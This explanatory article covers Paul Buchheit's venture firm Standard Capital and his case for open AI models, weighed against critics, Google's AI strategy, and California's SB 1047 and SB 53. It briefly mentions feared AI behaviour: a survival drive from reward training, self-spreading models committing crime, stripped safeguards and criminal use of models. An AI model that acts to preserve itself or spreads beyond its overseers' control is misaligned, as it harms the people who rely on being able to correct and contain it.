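YC announced Standard Capital on June 12, 2025. Buchheit had founded the investment firm with Dalton Caldwell, until then a managing partner at YC, and Bryan Berg, an early engineer at the payments company Stripe. Its first fund closed at $425 million, according to its law firm, Morrison Foerster. Standard Capital leads Series A rounds, the first large investment after a startup's initial (seed) funding, and accepts only companies that already have a product people want.

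Venture firms usually ask for 20 to 25 percent of a company at this stage, along with a seat on its board. Standard Capital asks for at least 10 percent and no seat. Buchheit points out that founders who sell a smaller share also raise less money. If a company is worth $50 million including the new investment, $10 million buys 20 percent of it and $5 million buys 10 percent. Any startup can apply in each of the four rounds a year, and the firm expects to fund about five per round. Instead of board meetings, the founders attend quarterly group office hours like those Buchheit began at YC.

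He says Standard Capital doesn't take a board seat because a board member's most important job is to fire the founder, and founders "don't like being fired". Forgoing a seat fits his belief that founders are a company's best protection against excessive caution. It also leaves Standard Capital without the usual way to intervene if a founder runs the company badly, though another investor may still ask for a seat.

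Buchheit is best described as a former YC partner, although sources differ. Morrison Foerster calls both him and Caldwell former YC partners, and when Standard Capital launched, Diana Hu, a partner at YC, congratulated the two of them and wrote that she would miss working together. The announcement, *Dalton Caldwell's Move to Partner Emeritus* (Tan, 2025), gave that title to Caldwell and referred only to "our very own Paul Buchheit". In early 2026 Standard Capital's website still listed Buchheit as "YC Partner", but the label appears beside "Gmail creator", so it may also describe a past role.

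Buchheit now stands to gain directly from AI startups. Standard Capital calls itself "AI-native", and Buchheit has said that it wants the top new AI founders and the top 2 percent of companies from YC. Startup Intros, a directory of deals, lists him as the lead investor in a $12 million round for Concourse in January 2026, which YC also joined. Partners in a venture fund normally receive a share of its profits. Buchheit probably also owns stakes in YC companies from his years there and from his own investing. In 2024 he estimated that half of YC's startups were building on OpenAI's technology.

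Such companies do better when powerful models are cheap, easy to obtain and lightly regulated, which is broadly what Buchheit argues for. He held these views before Standard Capital existed. By his own account he opposed regulation in 2015, when AI was still a research project with no revenue expected soon, though he was already a startup investor then. If he still has a financial interest in OpenAI, it gives him some reason to oppose free models that anyone can run, because they make it harder for OpenAI to charge for its own.

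## What Buchheit argues about AI, and how the argument holds up

Buchheit set out his views on AI most fully in 2024, in his interviews with Solana and on Lightcone. He added to them in January 2025 in Y Combinator's *AI Revolution*, another Lightcone episode. Most of the evidence now available to test those views is more recent.

Buchheit believes AI is on the path to AGI, though he thinks some pieces are still missing. For decades AI research used up money and produced little. Now investment produces useful systems, which attract more investment. He compares this cycle to a nuclear reaction going critical. He therefore thinks the main question is who will hold the power that AI creates.

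### The case for spreading AI

"AI either centralizes all the power or it decentralizes power," Buchheit told Solana. By centralization he means control by a government or a few large companies. He accepts that AI is "truly dangerous", but believes centralizing it makes it more dangerous.

Buchheit fears centralization most because it might be permanent. When gatekeepers take over a company, a startup can replace it. A government has no such competitor, but people can still criticize and organize against it. He expects AI to become part of the tools people use to write, communicate and moderate discussion. Whoever controlled those tools could stop people from forming objections as well as publishing them. At worst, he said on Lightcone, AI could create a totalitarian system "from which escape is impossible", with humans living like zoo animals.

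This is why he calls open models a litmus test for freedom. He argues that freedom of speech means little without the freedom to compose the ideas one wants to express. He holds up Linux as the example to follow, since anyone who dislikes the people running it can start their own version. He has direct experience of Linux's benefits from Google, which could afford its early clusters partly because it didn't have to buy a Windows license for every machine, and whose engineers once changed the core of Linux to fix a problem with Gmail.

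Buchheit expects liability to lead to control over what AI can say, because developers who are legally responsible for whatever people do with a model will restrict its output. He points to social media companies, which, as he sees it, kept people from discussing whether Covid came from a laboratory. He believes that outside pressure, including from advertisers, pushed the companies into this, and that vague rules about preventing harm would put the same pressure on AI developers.

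He also says that if everyone could use AI, it would be as if everyone had an IQ of 250, and a child could make an animated series as good as a Pixar film. He thinks nobody is wise enough to plan such a future in detail, so the best course is to give people good tools and let them decide.

His own main worry is the cost of training the largest models, which he calls "an inherently centralizing thing". A legal right to build AGI would help few people if building it took a trillion-dollar cluster. He hopes for better hardware and algorithms, since the human brain runs on roughly 15 watts. Such improvements would make any given level of ability cheaper for everyone, but they may not be enough to solve the problem, because a company with a hundred times more computing power could use them too and stay ahead.

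By January 2025 Buchheit was more hopeful. He counted about six competing models, including an open one from Meta, and said the world was on "basically, the best timeline". In 2015 he and his colleagues had feared that AI trained to maximize a reward would develop a drive to survive, as animals did. Language models were instead trained to predict the next token, or piece of text, and he thinks this produced intelligence without such a drive.

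That reassurance is weak. A system that predicts human writing can also learn to imitate the motives in it. And four months before the episode, OpenAI had released o1, which it trained partly by reinforcement learning, the reward-based method that had worried Buchheit.

### The opposing case

People who oppose releasing the weights of the most powerful models also fear that a mistaken release can't be undone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user, fix a fault or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, and anyone with some skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. *Regulating Machine Learning Open Source Software*, a policy paper that favors open models, quotes one such opponent, who warns against releasing language models that can survive and spread on their own, because such models would commit all kinds of crime.

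The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, separates the danger of people misusing AI from the danger of AI taking over. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, lists cybercrime and easier production of biological weapons among the misuses. Spreading models widely protects people against a monopoly, but it also makes the models available to anyone who wants to misuse them. It doesn't prevent a takeover by AI either, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever owns it.

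These critics can also reply that oversight need not create a monopoly. A government can require safety tests from several competing companies without owning any of them, as it does with aircraft and medicines. Matt Boulos, who leads policy and safety at the AI company Imbue, argues for legal and institutional frameworks to protect freedom, partly because he shares Buchheit's worry that AI could make power harder to resist.

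Buchheit calls people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" and says they always push for central control. He traces them to *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that predicted mass famines, and says they want a secret government laboratory to develop AI. The description fits some of them, since a few have proposed moving the most advanced work into a single international laboratory, but it does not fit Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project and is among the best-known people warning about AI. Rodriguez introduced her September 2025 interview with him by describing the danger that a handful of superintelligent systems would control "the robot armies, the information people see". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz weighs the risks of a world with one dominant AI against those of a world with many.

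The famine comparison is also inconclusive. Failed predictions are a good reason to be skeptical of new ones, but that includes Buchheit's own prediction of a catastrophe with a different cause.

The disagreement is mainly about which irreversible mistake is more likely, and whether defenders can keep up with attackers when both have the same tools. That probably depends on the kind of harm. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine against a new disease takes much longer to make and distribute.

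### Google after ChatGPT

If large companies are as cautious as Buchheit believes, Google should have struggled with AI. He knew Google's launch checklist first-hand, but he left in 2006, and he told Lightcone that he was describing its later AI work "as an outsider".

Buchheit thinks Google began to concentrate on protecting search around 2015, when it reorganized under a parent company, Alphabet, and its founders stepped back. The founders had pointed out in a 1998 paper that a search engine paid for by advertising has a reason to give worse answers, because people may then click on more advertisements. A chatbot that answers the question directly threatens advertising income. It is also certain to produce something offensive eventually, and Buchheit thinks regulators would have punished a famous monopoly for this far more than a little-known startup.

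Buchheit gives two examples of Google's caution. Noam Shazeer, who had built Google's spelling corrector, also built a chatbot there, and Buchheit says Google made the team replace its human name with LaMDA. Google also barred even its own researchers from using its image generator, Imagen, to make pictures of people. Buchheit concludes that Google would never have released such products if ChatGPT had not forced it to. Nobody can test that, though Google did have a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT and did not release it to the public.

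His forecast about Google's business is easier to check. On December 1, 2022, the day after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption". Hearing (2023) reproduced the post in *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines*. Buchheit expected AI to eliminate the search results page, where Google makes most of its money. He added that even if Google caught up, it could not fully use AI without destroying the most valuable part of its business.

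Two years later this had not happened. Alphabet's annual reports show that revenue from Google Search and related services rose 22 percent, from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. Google also announced in May 2025 that its own AI app, Gemini, had more than 400 million monthly users.

Buchheit was better at predicting the product. He wrote that AI would use the old search engine to gather information and then summarize it, as a human researcher would. In May 2024, Google began showing American users such summaries above its ordinary results, and it continued to sell advertisements.

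In the January 2025 Y Combinator episode, a host mentioned reports that Google was sending some websites about 15 percent fewer visitors. Even if that was typical, the websites were losing those visits, while Google could keep the users on its own page and show them advertisements there.

Google's recovery partly supports Buchheit's view of founders, because Sergey Brin returned to work on AI and the company brought Shazeer back in 2024 from his startup, Character.AI. But the recovery counts against the idea, put most strongly by Solana, that Google's gatekeepers had "already won". Buchheit says incentives explain how companies behave. Once ChatGPT was popular, doing nothing became the riskier choice for Google, and a cautious company with a lot of money and computing power was able to move quickly.

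### Who uses open models

Open models have spread much as Buchheit hoped. Airbnb, one of his investments, is an example. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. He called the model very good, fast and cheap.

Many popular open models are Chinese, which is a difficulty for Buchheit. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, estimates that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. It also found that Chinese open models made up as much as 30 percent of all AI use in some weeks of 2025.

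Buchheit argued that China was at a disadvantage because its models must lie about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, and that America led because of its freedom. He also warned against relying on Meta alone for open models. The censorship is real, but Chinese companies have still become the main suppliers of open models, which he considers essential to freedom. a16z warns that whoever supplies the models other people build on can influence the technology's direction and the norms built into it.

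An open model does offer some protection here. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. This is what Buchheit means by freedom to copy and change a system. People can also retrain an open model to remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with crime.

Criminals already use open models. In 2023 some were selling WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. But attackers use closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's closed model, in attacks on about thirty organizations. Anthropic could ban the group's accounts, but nobody can withdraw an open model like GPT-J from people who have already downloaded it.

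So keeping every model closed would not end this kind of crime, but it would let someone intervene. That matters more as models improve, because a developer has to decide whether to publish the weights before anyone knows all the ways people will use them.

"Open" is also a less exact test than Buchheit suggests. *Unbundling AI Openness*, a legal paper, points out that a developer can publish a model's weights but keep the training data secret. Users can then change the model but can't rebuild it from scratch, as they could with Linux. They also need expensive hardware to run the largest models.

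Counting the models on the market can also mislead. In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to Anthropic using its best model for its own AI research (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought this would create "a dangerous power imbalance" and argued for opening up such work as much as possible. If Howard is right, Buchheit's six competitors could all sell good models while one of them moves far ahead in private.

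### SB 1047 and the law that followed

SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, alarmed Buchheit more than any other bill in 2024. YC was campaigning against it. On Lightcone, YC's president, Garry Tan, said it would make developers personally or even criminally liable for things their models "might have a hand in doing". He compared this to jailing a car's designer because a drunk driver hit someone. Buchheit agreed, called it "incredibly insidious" and said nobody would want to touch a product that carried unlimited liability.

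The bill was much narrower than that. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations, and versions of them that another developer had spent more than $10 million adapting. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state could have sought civil penalties from developers that broke these rules.

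Tan's mention of criminal liability had some basis when the episode came out on August 10. The bill then required developers to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. Lying to the state in that certification would have been a crime, but the provision did not make developers criminally liable for what their users did. Legislators removed it later that month.

SB 1047 did not cover offensive opinions or disputed theories about Covid, so the censorship Buchheit described would have required further laws. Companies might still have made their models refuse too many requests as a precaution. Buchheit has relevant experience of that kind of caution, having watched Google's launch checklist grow, but he spoke about the law itself as an investor and an outsider.

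His argument about open models was better. The bill would have kept a developer responsible for its model after other people cheaply modified a copy, even if they removed its safeguards. A company can monitor a model on its own servers but can't control one that people have downloaded, so the bill might have discouraged companies from publishing their largest models, even though it exempted almost every startup.

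Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the strictest requirements, and the penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

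SB 53 shows that a state can regulate the largest companies without putting the same burden on small ones. The law does not make developers pay for harm their models cause, so it provides no evidence about whether Buchheit was right about liability.

His suspicion that companies seek rules for their own advantage has more support. In 2026 Techdirt quoted a report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, which could secure the two companies' lead. Those executives had their own interests, since some of their companies make open models or sell hardware to people who do. Whether a rule centralizes AI depends a good deal on who has to follow it and what it costs them. A license that only the richest laboratories could get would centralize AI far more than a requirement to publish a safety plan.

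### The worker on the video call

Buchheit also thinks that by 2033 AI could stand in for most people who work through a laptop and a camera. He made this forecast first in a post on Bookface, YC's private network for founders, and then on Lightcone. The AI would watch an employee's calls, typing and mouse movements, learn the patterns and "essentially deep fake that employee", so that colleagues on a call would not notice the difference. He gave this as an example of what would be possible, without insisting that companies would do it this way.

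The face and voice are the easier part. By January 2025 the startup Tavus had software that generated a realistic person on live video and replied in about 600 milliseconds. Some customers found this too fast, because the avatar seemed to interrupt them.

*Monday AI Radar 12* reported that in early 2026 Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gave AI a couple of his own recent projects, and it failed at them. The same newsletter quoted a description of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as a system that "pretty much builds itself" while a team helps and supervises it.

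Ho's result gives little reason to think Buchheit was too optimistic about 2033. It comes from only a couple of projects, and Ho's research is probably harder than much of the work people do on video calls. The forecast also has about seven years left.

Buchheit is less clear about what would happen to the people AI replaced. He fears that in a centralized world those in charge would decide they no longer needed most humans. In a freer world, he expects AI to make goods and medical care so cheap that everyone could afford them, and people to keep paying each other for things they value from humans, such as live music.

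Open models would not bring this about by themselves. An employer can replace its staff with a free model as easily as with an expensive one, and would keep more of the savings. Boulos lists this shift of power from workers to owners as a separate problem from the misuse of AI, and it could happen even if every model were open.
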